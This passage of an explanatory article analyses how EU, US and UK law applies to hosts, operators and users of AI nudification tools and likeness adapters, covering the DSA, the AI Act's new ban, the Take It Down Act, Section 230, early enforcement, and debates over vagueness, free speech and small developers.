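No US federal law specifically forbids making or sharing a likeness adapter of an adult. But anyone who trains an adapter on real CSAM has already broken the law by possessing the images, so prosecutors don't need a special offence for the model.

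### Hosts: what must a site do about a file?

A repository that hosts an adapter isn't an AI system either. It stores a file and delivers it on request, and the uploader is usually the first to make that file available. A hosting site's main duties in Europe therefore come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content that other people upload.

Under the DSA, anyone can report a file through a procedure that works roughly like this:

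1. The person sends a notice with the file's exact address and an explanation of why it is illegal. They normally give a name and email address, though not when reporting CSAM.
2. The site confirms that it received the notice and decides what to do. The decision has to be timely, careful and not arbitrary.
3. The site tells the person its decision and how to challenge it. If it removes or restricts the file, it also gives the uploader its reasons.

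A site isn't normally liable for illegal files it doesn't know about, and the DSA bars governments from requiring it to monitor everything users upload. But if a notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the site can no longer claim ignorance. It then has to act quickly to keep its protection from liability, though the law doesn't set a specific deadline.

A notice works well against an explicit picture of a real woman made without her consent, at least in countries where the picture is illegal, but less well against an adapter of her face whose page shows only portraits. The DSA doesn't define illegal material, so she would have to rely on another law, such as data-protection law, and the site might reasonably say that her claim needs a detailed examination. A notice about a complete undressing program should be much easier to judge, because the AI Act now bans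 supplying one commercially.

AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that in EU countries where non-consensual sexualised images are illegal, all online services, including small ones, must act on them. When it was written, Germany had not yet made such deepfakes a specific offence, but its justice ministry was drafting a bill.

The DSA's strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks of a whole service, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Civitai had far fewer visitors than that in late 2024, even worldwide. Shultz and colleagues criticise this part of the law because most of the harm they found was on small sites, often outside the EU. They searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or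 associated with it.

Only eight of these members appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online. Another 22 had pages under their names that showed their biography or portrait next to a link to an AI tool. Such a page invites people to make fake pictures, but it isn't an AI system and may contain no fake picture to remove. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to cover these "gateway" sites.

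In the United States, the Take It Down Act sets a deadline for removal, which the DSA does not, but it applies only to pictures. If a model's page includes a fake nude of a real woman and she sends a valid request, the site must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows about. The Act doesn't require the site to remove the model that made the picture, even if that model is an adapter trained to reproduce her face, so she might have to keep reporting new pictures made with it.

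The deadline is still an improvement. YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), an article from an advocacy outlet, describes a Texas schoolgirl, Elliston Berry, who spent eight and a half months trying to get pictures of herself removed from Snapchat.

US hosting sites also have a strong defence against lawsuits in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user uploads an adapter, the site can argue that the weights are that user's information, as a forum can with a post. This argument seems likely to succeed in many cases, though courts have rarely had to decide whether a model file is like a post. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal law, so a site that knowingly distributed CSAM could still be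 prosecuted.

### Operators: who is responsible for a Space?

A Space that edits photographs is almost certainly an AI system, because it combines a model with software and a web page where people can use it. If its author designed it to undress real people without their consent, its purpose is banned.

Spaces for ordinary image editing are much more common and harder to judge. The test would be whether fake nudes are a foreseeable and reproducible result, and whether the Space has adequate safeguards. Most of the leading models in the AI Forensics audit undressed a woman in a picture without the model being modified, so a Space that ran one of them and added no safeguards would have trouble meeting the new standard.

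It is less clear who would pay the fine. The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. For a Space, that is usually the author, who could be a company or a student sharing a weekend project. The student could argue that sharing the project wasn't a commercial activity, and Hugging Face could argue that it only rented or lent the student a computer.

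Both arguments are plausible, but it would be odd if accepting both left nobody responsible for a public undressing tool. Under the recitals, providers who keep effective control of a system through a platform or web interface should do more, for example by tracking misuse and reporting it. Hugging Face has that kind of control over Spaces because it can switch them off, even if it isn't legally their provider. It would still have to deal with notices under the DSA.

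The AI Act fills a gap in the DSA's coverage of commercial nudify websites. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA can apply to an AI tool inside a platform it covers, as with Grok on X, but may not apply to a separate nudify app. The AI Act applies to the AI system itself, whether or not it is part of such a platform.

In the United States, an operator has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230 than a host does. The law protects a service from liability for other people's information, but a service that generates a fake nude has helped create it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection might not extend to content an AI generates. The court didn't rule on the question, and an operator could argue that the user supplied the photograph and the idea.

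In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites under California's law against unfair business practices. By June 2025, ten of the sites had closed or become unavailable in California. In 2025, California passed a law that lets victims sue companies that knowingly help keep deepfake pornography services running. Suppliers have 30 days to stop after they receive evidence. Section 230 may limit some of these claims, but the law could still encourage web hosts and payment companies to drop such sites early.

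### Users: is it illegal to make a picture at home?

The AI Act bans using a system to make the prohibited material, but this probably doesn't apply to most hobbyists. The Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban would cover a photographer who made fake nudes for a business, but probably not a man at home who made one from a picture of his neighbour, though he might be breaking his own country's criminal law.

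A separate EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise some sexual deepfakes by June 2027. The requirement applies when someone makes such material and then makes it publicly accessible, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Countries can still leave private creation lawful.

Britain goes further, and since February 2026 has made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares the result. The rule on requests would cover someone who asks for a fake nude on a forum. It covers a bounty for a likeness adapter less clearly, because whoever posts the bounty is asking for a file that could make such pictures, and may never mention pornography.

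The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish the sexual images or threaten to, but not to make ones of adults and keep them private. YAC News reports that Molly Kelley, a law student in Minnesota, learned that a family friend had made sexual images of her and about 80 other women, but she knew of no law he had broken.

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a federal right to sue over such forgeries. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, but the House version has been in committee since May 2025. The bill will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Because it covers images, it wouldn't by itself require Civitai or Hugging Face to delete a model.

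A right to sue is most useful when the victim knows who was responsible and that person has money. It would help less against an anonymous 4chan user or a teenager with no savings.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's ban took effect only days ago, so it is too early to say whether it works. On the day it took effect, the Commission sent Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta requests for information under the DSA about how they prevent the spread of nudify apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These requests are not findings that anyone broke the law. Starting with these companies is sensible because many people find the apps through stores, searches and advertisements, but the Commission didn't announce similar requests to model-sharing sites.

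Kitson (2026) notes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that national authorities are the main enforcers of the ban. The Commission's AI Office deals with some systems, including those built into very large platforms. People can complain to these authorities or go directly to court. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, published before the ban became law, reports that one national regulator said the division of work between enforcers was not yet fully defined.

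Earlier enforcement mostly concerned large companies and finished services. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission, the Irish data-protection authority and two British regulators opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images such as Grok's. In November 2025, Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, fined the company behind one nudify site £50,000 for not checking users' ages. The fine was useful, but age checks that keep children off the site don't protect women from its adult customers. American authorities have seized the domains of sites that published deepfakes. None of these actions was against someone for uploading a likeness adapter.

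### Is the European standard too vague?

Much of the EU ban's effect on open-weight models depends on how regulators interpret "significant technical modification". Someone can switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by changing a little code, or load a pornographic adapter with a few clicks. If regulators consider these changes minor, hardly any open image generator may be safe enough to offer in the EU. If they consider them significant, a developer could comply by including a filter that most hobbyists would quickly remove.

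The recitals help a little by clarifying that providers have to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards, and that corrective measures only need to be reasonable for the way the provider released the system, including open-source releases. This takes into account that a developer can't recall a downloaded file. But they don't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard has to withstand, which is what developers most need to know.

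A more exact rule would have its own problems. A law that listed approved filters in 2023 might not have covered the editing models that now need only one photograph. A flexible standard can also require more of a company with a large safety team than of a student.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so providers must obey the ban for at least five weeks before the guidance is final. The Commission's earlier guidelines on prohibited AI practices were also non-binding, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). Finishing the guidance first would have been fairer, although the maker of an obvious nudify app has little need for it.

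### Lawful speech and small developers

The EU argues that its ban restricts free expression no more than necessary, because it covers only realistic, non-consensual depictions of identifiable people. It leaves out nudes of invented adults and non-realistic art. These limits resolve most of the concern about free expression, but perhaps not all of it, because a realistic nude of a president could be political satire and the ban has no specific exception for satire.

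In the United States, critics worry more about wrongful removals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the Take It Down Act's deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material without checking it properly, and that the Act has too few protections against false reports. A site with two moderators may well remove everything reported to it. But people can copy a picture thousands of times while a site investigates. A short deadline with a quick way to restore lawful pictures would be better than a slow process or permanent deletion.

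The burden on small open-source developers is also a reasonable concern. A large company can pay an outside firm to test its model, as Black Forest Labs did, but a volunteer probably can't afford to. The lower cap on fines helps small companies, but even 7% of turnover may be a lot for a business with thin profit margins. Legal advice could also cost more than the fine.

But the ban requires little of most hobbyists. Someone who uploads a watercolour adapter is unlikely to be supplying an AI system, and according to the recitals, the ban shouldn't stop developers from building technical capabilities. It mainly requires action from people who offer working image tools to the public. A basic filter may be free, and many of them could add one even if they couldn't afford extensive testing. It is unclear whether a basic filter would count as state of the art.

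Some victims' advocates think the ban is too narrow. Belén Luna Sanz, who campaigns for women's and digital rights, objects that it covers only identifiable victims, according to ComplexDiscovery. A woman may recognise her own body in a picture that hides her face, but find it hard to convince a regulator that it is hers. Without a requirement of this kind, though, the ban could cover realistic nudes of people who don't exist.

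Shultz and colleagues want the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. This could close the gap for adapters, but lawmakers would then have to decide, as hosting sites do, whether to forbid only files made for abuse or every file that could contribute to it.
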